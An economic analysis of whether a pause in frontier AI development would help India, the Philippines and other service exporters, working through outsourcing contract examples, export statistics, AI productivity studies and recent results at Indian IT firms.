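# Would India, the Philippines and other service exporters gain from a pause in frontier AI?

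## What these countries export and what a pause would stop

Several developing countries earn foreign currency by doing office work for companies in richer countries. Programmers in India maintain software for American banks, call-centre staff in the Philippines answer calls for American retailers, and clerks in both countries process payrolls and insurance claims. India sells by far the most, but the Philippines depends more on the trade relative to the size of its economy. Sri Lanka, Pakistan, Costa Rica, Kenya and South Africa sell similar services on a smaller scale.

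The trade in office work grew because the work can be done remotely, in countries where wages are low. AI models now do a growing part of the same work, at a cost that depends little on wages in Bengaluru or Manila. Some politicians, researchers and AI executives want to slow or halt the development of frontier AI, mostly for safety reasons. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the work of training more capable ones. If better models would take office work away from the countries that export it, a halt might let those countries keep more of it.

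A frontier pause here means a halt or enforced slowdown in training more capable models. Existing models would stay in use unless its terms also restricted them.

### A contract in Bengaluru and a contract in Manila

Suppose an insurance company in Ohio needs a hundred programmers to maintain its claims software. (The prices in this example and the next are round numbers, for illustration only.) Hiring them in Ohio would cost $120,000 each a year in pay and benefits, or $12 million in total. Instead, the insurer signs with a supplier in Bengaluru, the centre of India's software industry. Ninety engineers work there, and the insurer pays the supplier $50,000 a year for each. Of that, the supplier pays the engineer $25,000, spends $15,000 on offices, managers and salespeople, and keeps $10,000. Five more engineers fly from India to Ohio to work with the insurer in person, and five Americans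 employed by the supplier's US subsidiary handle design and meetings. The insurer pays $120,000 a year for each of these ten. Its total bill is $5.7 million a year, and the entire saving of $6.3 million comes from the ninety engineers in Bengaluru.

This is a contract for IT services, which means building, maintaining and running software and computer systems for client organisations. The supplier makes its money through labour arbitrage, earning a margin from the gap between wages where the client is and wages where the work is done. *India's Technology Services* (2026), from the Indian government's policy think tank NITI Aayog, lists "cost arbitrage" among the sector's strengths, beside exports and engineering depth. Most of the gap goes to the client. A supplier could charge $100,000 for an engineer in Bengaluru and still be cheaper than one in Ohio, but a local rival would undercut it,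 so the price settles much nearer to Indian costs than to American ones, and India gains mainly the salaries.

A US phone company that needs a million hours of customer support a year, the work of roughly five hundred full-time agents, would pay $30 an hour in the United States. A company in Manila might charge $11 an hour, pay the agent $4, spend $5 on the building, supervisors, training and phone lines, and keep $2 in profit. The client would then pay $11 million a year instead of $30 million. Business process outsourcing, or BPO, is the contracting out of routine operations such as customer support, payroll or claims handling. The Philippine industry groups BPO with IT services under the name IT-BPM. If the Manila company is foreign-owned, the $2 profit belongs to foreign shareholders, and the Philippines keeps the wages, rent and taxes.

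The Ohio insurer could also bypass the supplier by opening its own office in Bengaluru and hiring the ninety engineers itself. Such an office is called a global capability centre, or GCC. The insurer would then pay the Indian subsidiary that runs the office. Statisticians would still record an Indian export, because a company resident in India would have sold a service to a company abroad.

Under all of these arrangements, clients have traditionally paid according to the number of people working. NITI Aayog describes an industry moving from billable hours towards payment for results, but a tool that halves the hours worked still halves the bill for any client who pays by the hour.

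### How large the trade is

Nasscom, India's technology industry association, publishes the broadest figures. Its release *India's tech industry continues to redefine AI-led transformation, efficiency and skilling* (2026) estimates the industry's revenue at $315 billion in the year to March 2026. IT services account for $149 billion, engineering and research for $63 billion, outsourced business processes for $59 billion, software products for $23 billion and hardware for $21 billion. Foreign clients provide just over three quarters of this revenue. Outlook Business, reporting on the same release, puts the industry's workforce at 5.95 million.

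Figures for the Philippines usually come from the industry's own body, the IT & Business Process Association of the Philippines. It estimates that the sector had roughly $40 billion of exports and 1.9 million workers in 2025, according to SunStar's *IT-BPM eyes $42B exports, near 2 million jobs in 2026*.

| | India, year to March 2026 | Philippines, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $315 billion (Nasscom) | about $40 billion, counted as exports (SunStar) |
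| Exports | $246 billion (Nasscom) | about $40 billion |
| Workers | 5.95 million (Outlook Business) | about 1.9 million |
| Revenue per worker | about $53,000 | about $21,000 |
| Size relative to GDP | about 7%, on earlier revenue of $265 billion (NITI Aayog) | more than 8% |

Revenue per worker here is total revenue divided by the number of workers, and the Indian figure includes some hardware and domestic sales. Even so, a Philippine job in this sector brings in well under half as much revenue as an Indian one, which is a large enough gap to be meaningful.

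The GDP shares overstate both sectors' contributions to the economy. NITI Aayog appears to have divided revenue by GDP, since $265 billion is 7% of about $3.8 trillion, roughly the size of the Indian economy at the time. The Philippine share looks like the same calculation. But GDP measures value added, which is revenue minus what a firm buys from other firms. The correction should be modest for businesses that spend most of their money on salaries, since they buy relatively little from other firms.

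India's central bank gives a lower export figure than Nasscom. Reserve Bank of India data on the balance of payments, the national record of transactions with the rest of the world, show software services exports of $203.7 billion for the same year, as reported in Business Standard's *India's software services exports boom leaves IT companies behind* (2026). The Ohio contract shows how the $42 billion gap arises. The central bank's figure includes the $4.5 million that the insurer pays for engineers in Bengaluru. It leaves out the $0.6 million for the five who flew to Ohio, because it covers only off-site work. It also leaves out the $0.6 million for the five Americans, because international accounting rules treat the subsidiary that employs them as an American business. Nasscom counts the full $5.7 million because its figure covers the worldwide business of Indian companies.

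The national totals differ for the same reasons. The central bank also surveys software exporters each year, and Business Standard's *India's software services exports rise 8.2% to $221.4 bn in FY26* (2026) reports the latest results: $18.4 billion of on-site work and $17.9 billion of local sales by Indian companies' foreign affiliates. Adding both to $203.7 billion gives $240 billion, which leaves a gap of only about $6 billion between the central bank's total and Nasscom's.

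A difference of that size is normal. The Reserve Bank of India's survey total and Nasscom's differed by less than half a percent in 2015-16 and, according to the bank's *Survey on Computer Software and Information Technology Enabled Services Exports* (2018), by about 3% the following year. Nasscom's latest figure is also an estimate made in February, before the year had ended. The agreement is slightly weaker evidence than it seems, because the same 2018 article lists Nasscom among the sources for the balance-of-payments figure. The survey is a firmer check. In the latest round, 2,363 of 7,569 companies replied, and they accounted for about 89% of estimated exports.

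Business Standard's November article gives a higher Nasscom figure, saying exports rose to $264.4 billion from $233.3 billion a year earlier. Two digits are probably swapped, because the 5.6% growth Business Standard had reported in February would bring exports to $246.4 billion.

The $203.7 billion figure is the better starting point for estimating how a pause would affect India's national income, because money that an Indian company's subsidiary pays to Americans in Ohio is mostly American income.

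India's ten largest listed IT companies, including Tata Consultancy Services and Infosys, earned foreign revenue equal to only a third of the country's software exports, according to Business Standard. Much of the rest comes from private limited companies, which made 60.8% of exports in a Reserve Bank of India survey. The bank had earlier linked their rising share to foreign software companies setting up Indian subsidiaries. A fall in Infosys's share price is therefore an imperfect guide to India's total software export earnings.

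It is also hard to say how much of India's trade resembles the Manila contract. The Reserve Bank of India's latest *Survey on Computer Software and Information Technology Enabled Services Exports* (2025) puts BPO exports at $55.8 billion and IT services exports at $147 billion in the year to March 2025. But $42.3 billion of the BPO total is in a category called "other", compared with $8.2 billion for finance, accounting and tax work. The "other" category includes companies that sell a mixture of services and do not split their revenue, and some of them presumably run call centres.

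The United States bought 54.1% of India's software services exports, worth $119.7 billion, in the year to March 2026, and the United Kingdom bought another 15.4%. A US government decision about how American companies may build or use AI would therefore affect the buyers of more than half of these exports.

### Four kinds of limit

The various proposals for a "pause" would have quite different effects on the two contracts. Suppose the Ohio insurer already gives its programmers an AI coding tool, and the phone company is testing an AI agent on some of its lines.

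A halt in training stops AI companies from making a more capable model, but both clients keep the tools they have. The insurer can still extend the coding tool to every team, and the phone company can still move more calls to the agent, up to the limit of what existing models can handle. The halt therefore protects work in Bengaluru and Manila only if it involves tasks that today's models cannot yet do well.

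A cap on the rate of capability gains is weaker than a pause because training continues. The next model arrives later, or improves less on the last one, than it would without the cap. Work that a better model would have automated next year might last until the year after.

A delay in releasing finished models holds back clients, but the AI company already has the model. Clients wait while someone tests it or writes safeguards. If the company can use the model in the meantime to help build the next one, the gap between the clients' old model and the new one may be larger than usual when the wait ends. Exporters would then see little change during the delay and a larger change after it.

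A deployment limit restricts where or how AI models may be used, rather than the training of new ones. For example, a law could require a human to answer customer calls. Of the four, only a deployment limit could make the phone company stop using its existing AI agent.

Current proposals lean heavily towards the first three. The nearest thing to a legislated halt is a US bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, which Congress has not passed. The bill would pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator is running and has set rules and a process for reviewing models, according to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. The September announcement from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, described this pause as temporary. After the pause ended, the review process could delay the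 release of models.

The bill also permanently bans developing or deploying superintelligent AI. Sanders and Casar define this as any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Under a narrow reading, the ban would not affect anything that a call centre's clients use now. But a broad reading might include some of the strongest models already on sale, in which case the ban would help exporters far more than the pause does.

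The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wants a longer pause. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) says the group favors pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, then trying to negotiate an international slowdown lasting many years. It wants the international deal because it thinks safety work needs much more time than America's lead over China would provide. Exporters would have their own reason to care whether other countries joined, because if only American companies stopped, the Ohio insurer might in time buy its better coding tool from a company in another country.

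The AI companies' own proposals are milder. In September, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, called for a slower pace in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), but wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". The essay asks for outside evaluators inside each company, coordinated limits on the rate of progress among companies in democracies, and an attempt at agreement with authoritarian governments. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned these proposals into principles for a law, including speed limits to keep AI from taking over the building of its own successors, and called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". The proposals would cap the rate of progress, and their testing and audits could also delay a release. OpenAI also wants pacing, according to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz,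 2026).

Anthropic has also begun to act on these principles by itself. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it in research on making later models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes the promise, finds the 14 days absurdly short and wants development to stop. The length hardly matters to Bengaluru's service exporters, because the rule restricts Anthropic's own research and doesn't restrict clients.

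One other bill, by Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, fits none of the four kinds. It would stop the construction or upgrading of all new AI data centre projects until Congress passes comprehensive AI legislation, according to the text quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. AI companies train models in data centres and also run them there for paying customers, so a shortage of data centres could slow training and make existing models more expensive to use. That would help a call centre that competes with them on price.

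None of these proposals would forbid an American company from replacing Filipino agents or Indian programmers with a model it can already buy. They could help the exporters only by holding back better models or making current ones scarcer. The questions are whether that would raise the income of India, the Philippines and the smaller exporters, after subtracting what they would lose by going without better AI themselves, and whether the gain would be large enough to persuade their governments to support a pause.

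## How AI raises or lowers demand for exported service work

AI can cut the hours in an outsourcing contract, push down its price at renewal or take the work away from the supplier. It can also create work, since clients buy more software when it gets cheaper, and someone has to install the AI and check what it does. Export revenue falls only if these losses exceed the revenue from new work.

### Fewer hours, then lower prices

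Suppose the ninety engineers in Bengaluru start using an AI coding tool on the Ohio insurer's claims software. In January 2026, Sangeeta Gupta, chief strategy officer of Nasscom, estimated that such tools can automate 30–40% of code writing (Singh 2026, *How India’s IT sector is facing up to the AI threat*). The share of total hours saved is smaller, because engineers also test software, agree changes with users and keep old systems running. If writing code takes up a third of their time, automating 35% of it saves about 12% of their hours. The saving is probably larger now, because coding tools have improved so much since Gupta's estimate.

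AI deflation is the fall in the price of a given service as AI cuts the labour it needs and clients demand the saving. If an insurer pays its supplier by the hour, its bill falls at once. If it pays a fixed fee, the supplier keeps the saving until the contract is up for renewal. The insurer then asks for a discount, and a rival with the same tools will offer one if the supplier won't.

Kashish, in a newsletter from the Indian stockbroker Zerodha, collected what Indian IT executives told investors in the year to March 2026. C. Vijayakumar, chief executive of HCL Technologies, roughly guessed that a deal once worth $100 million might now be worth $80 million. He expected the services most at risk, about 40% of the industry, to shrink by 3–5% a year for a few years, and put the drag on HCL's own revenue at 2–3% a year. The chief financial officer of Infosys said that clients would get most of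 the productivity savings, but that new AI work was selling at better prices. Clients know what the old work used to cost and can compare bids for it, but they have little to compare the new work with.

### Work that leaves the supplier

The insurer might also stop using the supplier. If the insurer opens its own centre in Bengaluru, the supplier loses the contract but India keeps the export. This seems to be common, since Singh writes that many global capability centres do work that would otherwise have gone to outside IT companies. If the insurer brings the job back to Ohio, India loses the export. The phone company could go further and hand calls to an AI agent. Nobody in any country is then paid to answer those calls, and the Manila call centre earns nothing from them unless the phone company pays it to run the AI.

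An offshore supplier has more to lose from heavy automation than a domestic one because it wins contracts through low wages. If an insurer uses ninety engineers in Bengaluru, each paid $70,000 a year less than one in Ohio, it saves $6.3 million a year in wages. If AI shrinks the team by 30%, to sixty-three, the insurer still saves $4.4 million and has little reason to move the work. But if better AI shrinks the team to nine, it saves only $630,000. The AI costs the same in either place, and managing a distant team adds costs such as travel, security reviews and late-night meetings. If those came to $500,000 a year regardless of team size, the insurer would be only $130,000 better off and might prefer nine engineers in Ohio. A supplier in Ohio would lose as many hours of work to AI, but it has no wage advantage to lose and might gain the nine remaining jobs.

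AI could also make offshore staff more attractive. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026), a study of coding assistants and hiring, argues that if the tools reduce offshore engineers' disadvantages in productivity and coordination, their low wages become a stronger reason to hire them. It also gives a counterargument, that the tasks a company can send abroad may be easier to write as explicit steps and therefore easier to automate. Both could be right at different times, since Bengaluru might gain work while AI helps engineers and lose it once AI replaces most of them.

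### New work from cheaper software and from AI

AI could raise demand for exported service work by making software cheaper to build. An insurer that would never pay $10 million to replace a thirty-year-old claims system might pay $5 million. Nandan Nilekani, chairman of Infosys, expects something like this on a large scale. According to Kashish, he told investors that building software has become so simple that companies may build programs they used to buy. Some of the money that now goes to American software vendors could then go to engineers in Bengaluru. But if the insurer's own staff built the program with an AI tool, no supplier would earn anything from it.

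AI companies and their customers also need people. HCL has won a contract worth over $100 million to help a technology company build and run AI data centres, and Wipro has one to help another company run and improve its frontier models. Tech Mahindra says that almost a tenth of its business process work is for technology companies that are creating and tuning AI models. (Some of these jobs exist only because companies keep training new models.)

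The new work is still small. HCL's advanced AI services brought in $155 million in a recent quarter, about 5% of its revenue, and Vijayakumar hopes they will grow by 25–30% a year. That growth would add a little over 1% to HCL's total revenue in the first year, while AI deflation would take away 2–3%. The new work would need to keep growing at that rate into a third or fourth year before it covered the loss.

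Frank D'Souza, who co-founded the IT services company Cognizant, is more hopeful about the long run. Slomski, in a brief for Northeastern University, reports a talk in which D'Souza predicted that AI would profoundly disrupt India's IT companies, but that a more technology-intensive world would need people in entirely new kinds of jobs. In the 1990s, cheap bandwidth similarly disrupted IT work in rich countries and created India's export industry. D'Souza now manages a fund that invests in technology services, so he has a financial interest in that prediction. The precedent is also awkward for India, because the new jobs in the 1990s went to a different country from the old ones.

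### A simple model of revenue

A short formula can combine these effects. Let *a* be the share of hours that AI saves on one unit of work, such as a software update or a resolved call. If the supplier passes the whole saving on, the price of that unit also falls by *a*. Clients respond by buying more, and *e*, the price elasticity of demand, measures how much more. With a constant elasticity, a price that is (1 − *a*) times the old one brings a quantity that is (1 − *a*)^(−*e*) times the old one, where ^ marks a power. Revenue is price times quantity. Finally, let *s* be the share of work that leaves the supplier, either because the client takes it in-house or because an AI agent does it. Then:

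**new revenue ÷ old revenue = (1 − *s*) × (1 − *a*)^(1 − *e*)**

Suppose AI saves 30% of the hours, so *a* = 0.3. If *e* is 0.5, clients buy about 20% more work at the lower price, and revenue falls to 0.7^0.5, or about 84%, of what it was. If *e* is 1, they buy 43% more and revenue doesn't change. If *e* is 1.5, they buy 71% more and revenue rises.

| Clients' response to price (*e*) | Change in revenue if no work leaves (*s* = 0) | Change if a tenth of the work leaves (*s* = 0.1) |
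|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −16% | −25% |
| 1 | none | −10% |
| 1.5 | +20% | +8% |

With a tenth of the work gone, *e* has to be about 1.3 for the supplier to break even.

Nobody knows *e* precisely for these services, but it is probably higher for software than for phone support. Most large companies have a list of software projects they can't afford. Cheaper support doesn't give a phone company's customers more billing problems, although the company might offer longer hours or take calls from customers it used to send to a web page. If so, the same AI saving would do more harm to call-centre work in Manila than to software work in Bengaluru.

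HCL's experience looks like an elasticity of 1. Vijayakumar said the total value of its deals was flat but took at least 25% more effort to reach, and 25% more deals at 80% of the old price would bring in the same revenue. However, HCL may have taken some of those deals from Infosys or Wipro, which would keep HCL's revenue up without adding to India's. A single company's elasticity is therefore a poor guide to the whole country's.

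The formula also leaves out who keeps the saving. Suppose the supplier passes on only half of it, so that the price falls by 15% while the hours per unit still fall by 30%. With *e* at 0.5 and no work leaving, revenue falls by 8% instead of 16%, but total hours worked fall by 24% instead of 16%, because the smaller discount attracts less new work. This benefits the supplier's shareholders at the expense of its workers. If the shareholders are foreign, as they might be in Manila, the country could lose income even though its export revenue is higher than if the supplier had passed on the full saving.

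Hourly contracts can have the opposite effect on profits. The insurer pays $4.5 million a year for its ninety engineers in Bengaluru, of which $0.9 million is the supplier's profit. If the team shrinks to sixty-three, the insurer pays $3.15 million and the supplier's wage bill falls to about $1.6 million. But if the supplier still has to spend $1.35 million on the same offices, managers and salespeople, its profit falls by three quarters, to $225,000. This is one reason suppliers want to charge for results. Tech Mahindra's chief executive has proposed charging by the "service token", a unit of finished work that costs the client the same whether a person or an AI did it. A supplier with such a contract could replace workers with AI and keep its revenue until a rival offered a cheaper token. It would also have to pay for the AI, and much of that money would probably go to American companies,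 so India would keep less of each dollar of exports.

If suppliers need fewer engineers, salaries in Bengaluru may stagnate or fall, and suppliers could then cut prices further and win back some work. India would keep more jobs than if wages had held up, but earn less from each.

### What an AI assistant did for support staff

The best-known measurement of *a* in this trade comes from *Generative AI at Work*, which Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond circulated in 2023 and published in a journal in 2025. They studied the support staff of a large software company, most of whom worked in the Philippines and helped small businesses in the United States. The company gave them an assistant, built on OpenAI's GPT-3, that suggested replies during chats with customers. It introduced the assistant in stages, so the economists could compare agents who had it with agents who were still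 waiting for it.

The 2023 version covered 5,179 agents, according to *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023), a review of research on generative AI. The assistant raised the number of issues agents resolved per hour by about 14% on average, a figure that *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) also gives. Novices and less skilled agents improved by 34%, while the most experienced hardly gained. An agent who resolves 14% more issues per hour spends about 12% less time on each, so *a* is 0.12. If *e* is 0.5, a supplier would lose about 6% of its revenue.

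An assistant of this kind might even help call centres in Manila. With it, new agents became useful sooner and fewer agents quit, which both matter to call centres because they are always replacing staff. People still handled every chat, so Manila would keep the full cost advantage of its lower wages.

In *Generative AI in Action*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave a similar assistant to randomly chosen agents at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer. These agents finished chats faster and got better ratings, but their customers were about as likely as before to come back with the same problem within three days. Agents who had the best ratings before the trial did worse with the tool, apparently because it disrupted the way they handled several chats at once. A supplier that bills for each resolved problem might therefore gain less than the faster chats suggest.

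### Chats and calls without a human

Systems newer than GPT-3 can hold the whole conversation. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of this at Alibaba in August 2024 with 647 workers. Some workers supervised an AI agent that dealt with standardised chats, while others handled everything themselves. Fewer than 10% of chats were simple enough for the AI, and it finished 35% of those it took on without human help, so at most 3.5% of all chats were completed without a worker.

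The chats that the AI finished alone were 65% shorter than comparable chats handled by workers, and customers were no more likely to contact Alibaba again, but they rated the service almost one point lower on a five-point scale. When the AI annoyed a customer before a worker took over, the chat lasted 41% longer than if a worker had handled it from the start, and more of these customers had to contact Alibaba again.

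The outsourcing industry has also begun using AI agents in its own hiring. *Voice AI in Firms*, by Jabarian and Henkel, describes a randomised experiment in which either a human recruiter or an AI voice agent interviewed job applicants. All 70,884 applications were for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines, according to ERE's *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study* (2025). Human recruiters still made the hiring decisions, and applicants interviewed by the AI were 12% more likely to get an offer. They were also 17% more likely to stay in the job, according to Poets&Quants for Execs' *AI Did The Job Interview. The Results Shocked Everyone*. The recruiting company belongs to Teleperformance, one of the largest outsourcing firms, so in this case the savings from AI went to a supplier. The experiment also shows that AI can already hold a structured phone conversation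 of the kind that call centres sell.

Customer calls are harder, because the AI has to look up accounts and change them correctly. *VAmoS Part Deux* (Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026) tested fourteen voice systems in September on simulated calls to an electricity company. Each caller wanted two to four things done, and some were angry or had a television on in the background. The best system completed 45% of the calls and the worst 17%. With the television on, the systems averaged under 9%. These results probably understate how well the systems would do on typical calls, since the researchers deliberately chose difficult combinations of requests. On an earlier, easier set of credit-card calls, voice systems completed 43% to 71%.

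The leading systems cost about 20 cents a call, excluding phone lines and hosting. In the Manila example, a ten-minute call costs the phone company $1.83, against $5 in the United States. If the company tries the best AI on every call and sends the 55% that fail to agents in Manila, its average cost drops to $1.22. With American agents as the backup, the average would be $2.98, more than the company pays in Manila without any AI, so it has good reason to keep its Filipino agents. But those agents lose 45% of their calls, so *s* is 0.45, far more than the 0.1 in the table.

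If the AI completed 90% of calls, the average call would cost 39 cents with human backup in Manila and 71 cents with human backup in the United States. Moving the remaining human work to Manila would save the phone company 32 cents a call, down from $3.17, and some companies would pay that much to keep the work in the United States.

This calculation assumes the company knows which calls have failed, but often it wouldn't. In more than half of the calls the simulated customer thought had gone well, the AI had got something wrong. A real customer would discover the mistake when the next bill came. Someone has to catch such mistakes, and the same agents in Manila could be employed to check the AI's calls.

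Gartner (2026), a business research firm, forecasts that AI will cost more than $3 per resolved query by 2030, which is more than many offshore agents cost. It expects data centres to become more expensive, AI companies to stop subsidising their prices and clients to give AI harder problems. If the forecast is right, the wage gap will matter again. But the best system in Meyer and colleagues' test cost about 47 cents per completed call, so the cost would have to rise more than sixfold to reach $3. Gartner's figure may include staff and other costs that Meyer and colleagues leave out, which would explain part of the difference. Even so, $3 seems more plausible for the hardest queries than for a routine call about a bill.

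### Companies that went back to people

In a well-known case, the Swedish payments company Klarna stopped hiring in 2024 and let an AI agent handle most customer support inquiries, but began recruiting human agents again in May 2025. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that focusing too much on cost had lowered quality (Fortune, 2025).

Klarna didn't go back to its old staffing, though. Six months later its AI was doing the work of 853 full-time agents, up from 700 at the start of the year, and had saved $60 million, according to Customer Experience Dive. Its quarterly spending on customer service and operations had risen 19% over the year, from $42 million to $50 million, but active users had grown 32%, so it was spending about a tenth less per user even after it started hiring people again. The new agents were freelancers for its outsourcing division.

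In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs, saying a voice bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week, according to ITPro. The union said that calls were increasing and that managers were offering overtime to cope. Within weeks the bank apologised and let the workers stay, Information Age reports. According to the same article, the bank had also been hiring more than a hundred software engineers in India that year, a few months after dismissing hundreds of Australian staff.

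Bussewitz (2026) writes in *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts...* that it is hard to know how often companies reverse these cuts, partly because they don't always announce it. Gartner predicts that half of the companies that blamed AI for job cuts will rehire people for similar work by 2027. Service exporters would benefit only if the rehired workers were in their countries. The 45 jobs saved at Commonwealth Bank were in Australia, so saving them didn't help workers in the Philippines. But a company that finds it still needs people, and still wants to save money, might well look for them abroad.

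Counting job cuts may also miss work that exporters would otherwise have gained. When Gartner surveyed 321 customer service leaders in October 2025, only 20% had reduced their number of agents because of AI. Most said staffing was steady while they served more customers. If a phone company did the same, its call centre in Manila would keep the contract but would not be asked for the extra agents that the company's growth would once have required.

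## What AI has done to India's technology exports so far

India's software services exports rose 12.8% in the year to March 2026, from $180.6 billion to $203.7 billion, which suggests that AI has hardly hurt India. But the combined revenue of its ten largest listed IT companies rose only 3.6%, to $93.3 billion, according to Business Standard, so something seems to be hurting Infosys and its rivals.

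The gap is older than generative AI. In the year to March 2018, the ten companies' revenue was equal to 71.9% of India's software exports. Business Standard's growth figures imply that this had dropped to about 65% by the year to March 2021, well before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. It then fell faster, reaching 45.8% in the latest year. (The percentage isn't strictly a share, because the companies' revenue includes sales in India and the work of American staff in Ohio, and the export figure includes neither.)

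### Multinationals' own centres

The usual explanation is that multinationals are doing more of the work themselves in global capability centres (GCCs). G Chokkalingam, founder of the research firm Equinomics, told Business Standard that GCCs have increased their revenue rapidly and taken market share from independent IT companies.

The totals are consistent with this explanation. Exports rose by $23.1 billion and the ten companies' revenue by $3.2 billion, so other exporters must account for about $20 billion of the growth. But that $20 billion also includes growth at foreign IT companies that employ people in India, such as Cognizant, and at thousands of smaller suppliers. Working out the GCCs' share would require yearly figures for their jobs and billings, which Business Standard doesn't give. It calls the GCC account only "one possible explanation".

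The account is also incomplete, because GCCs can't raise India's exports just by taking work from Indian suppliers. Suppose the Ohio insurer opens its own centre in Bengaluru and hires the supplier's ninety engineers. The supplier charged $4.5 million a year for them, including $0.9 million of profit. A GCC usually charges its parent company its costs plus a markup, so with a 15% markup it would bill about $4.1 million, and India's recorded exports would fall slightly. For exports to have grown by 12.8%, foreign companies must also have sent India a lot of work that no Indian supplier was doing before. They would be unlikely to do that if AI were already replacing Indian engineers on a large scale.

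AI may have caused some of the shift to GCCs. IT executives say customers are using AI to take tasks in-house, according to a Reuters report in Tuoi Tre News, *AI reshapes India's IT services sector contracts* (2026). Some of those tasks may go to GCCs in Bengaluru, but GCCs can replace people with AI too. Standard Chartered, a British bank, plans to cut more than 7,000 jobs worldwide, many of them in its back offices in Chennai and Bengaluru, according to Ellison's *India's IT Giants Are Cutting Jobs* (2026).

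### Jobs at the five largest companies

Ellison also reports that the five largest IT companies (Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), Infosys, HCL, Wipro and Tech Mahindra) lost a net 7,389 staff in the year to March 2026, their first fall in two decades. The figure is second-hand, but it is consistent with other numbers. The five companies added 3,097 people in the first half of that year, according to Business Standard's *IT companies add 16,055 employees in H1FY27, but demand remains weak* (2026), so Ellison's figure implies that they lost about 10,500 in the second half. TCS alone lost about 8,800 in those six months, which leaves about 1,700 for the other four. TCS had 593,314 employees in September 2025, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *TCS Puts AI at the Center of its Operating Model*, and about 584,500 the following March. The March number is the 593,798 that TCS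 reported for June 2026 minus the 9,279 it had added since March, a figure from Moneycontrol Hindi's *TCS Hiring* (2026).

Over the full year, TCS's job cuts exceeded the five companies' combined fall in headcount. TCS cut over 23,000 jobs, by Ellison's count, so the other four must have added about 16,000. It had announced 12,000 layoffs in July 2025, and its headcount then fell by 20,000 in a single quarter. Severance for mid-level and senior staff cost ₹11.35 billion, or about $130 million (The Week, *TCS Q2 net up 1.4 pc on wider margins*, 2025). TCS's chief executive, K. Krithivasan, blamed a skills mismatch and denied that productivity gains from AI were the reason. Hiring at the other four companies partly supports his account, since they sell similar services and can buy the same AI tools.

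The five companies then added 16,055 people between April and September 2026. TCS added 13,537 of them but still had about 15,000 fewer employees than in June 2025. The other four added only about 2,500 in total.

Many of the new staff are fresh graduates. Infosys hired 8,000 in those six months and Wipro 1,000. TCS took on 10,000, according to Dhruvaraj (2026), in *TCS adds 4,458 employees in Q2, on boards 10,000 freshers*, and HCL hired 6,136 in the September quarter alone, according to Free Press Journal's *HCLTech Adds 6,450 Employees In September Quarter* (2026). That makes over 25,000 graduates, while total staff rose by only 16,055. Unless many of the graduates left at once, the number of other employees must have fallen by about 9,000. (UnearthInsight, a research firm, counts only 12,000–13,000 graduates at the five companies, which is hard to reconcile with what the companies say.)

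Neeti Sharma, chief executive of the staffing company TeamLease Digital, told Business Standard that layoffs exceed replacement hiring, particularly for people with five to twelve years' experience in software maintenance, manual testing and technical support. She said AI is reducing the routine work in those jobs. Hiring for AI, cloud computing and security is growing by about 16% a year, but the people being laid off may not have the skills for that work.

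Companies are hiring beginners even as AI does more of the simple work. One possible reason is that AI helps beginners most, as in the call-centre experiment with GPT-3, where the assistant helped novices far more than experts. A graduate with a good coding tool might now do much of what an engineer with ten years' experience used to do, for a much lower salary.

### Results to September 2026

The largest companies are still growing, though slowly. The table shows their results for the September quarter, with revenue growth from EconoTimes' *HCLTech Leads Four Major Indian IT Firms in Q2 Revenue Growth* (2026). The growth rates for HCL, Infosys and TCS are in constant currency, which excludes the effect of exchange rates.

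| Company | Revenue, change on previous quarter | Staff, change in the quarter | Reported AI revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| HCL | +2.3% | +6,450 | $219 million |
| Infosys | +1.2% | +4,480 | 10.5% of revenue |
| TCS | +0.5% | +4,258 | about $775 million |
| Wipro | none | large fall | no figure |

Tech Mahindra grew fastest of the five, at 7.2%, according to Business Standard's *BFSI demand, AI revenue help Indian IT firms weather Q2 growth slowdown* (2026).

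Some of this growth came from sales within India rather than exports. In the June quarter, TCS's revenue was 3.2% higher than a year earlier in constant currency. Its sales in India, about 6% of the total, grew by 22.9%, which accounted for about two fifths of the increase. Revenue from the rest of the world grew by only about 2%.

Smaller companies are growing much faster. Revenue in the same quarter rose by 16% at Persistent Systems and by a third at Coforge, compared with 1–3% at TCS, Infosys, HCL and Wipro, according to Tuoi Tre News. Persistent's chief executive, Sandeep Kalra, said its clients were also asking for the same work for 25–30% less, but that AI was helping the company win larger deals. A client that once chose TCS for its half a million employees has less reason to if AI does part of the work. AI may therefore be hurting TCS partly by helping Persistent, and India loses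 nothing when one Indian company takes a contract from another.

### Does AI revenue add to sales?

TCS says its AI revenue is running at $3.1 billion a year, up from $2.6 billion one quarter earlier. That is about $775 million a quarter, up from $650 million. Subtracting these amounts from total revenue in each quarter gives the change in non-AI revenue.

| TCS revenue | June quarter 2026 | September quarter 2026 | Change |
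|---|---|---|---|
| AI | $650 million | $775 million | +$125 million |
| Everything else | $6,974 million | $6,867 million | −$107 million |
| Total | $7,624 million | $7,642 million | +$18 million |

For every extra dollar of AI revenue, TCS lost about 86 cents of other revenue. This figure is approximate because TCS rounds its AI revenue to the nearest $100 million a year, but other revenue clearly fell as AI revenue grew.

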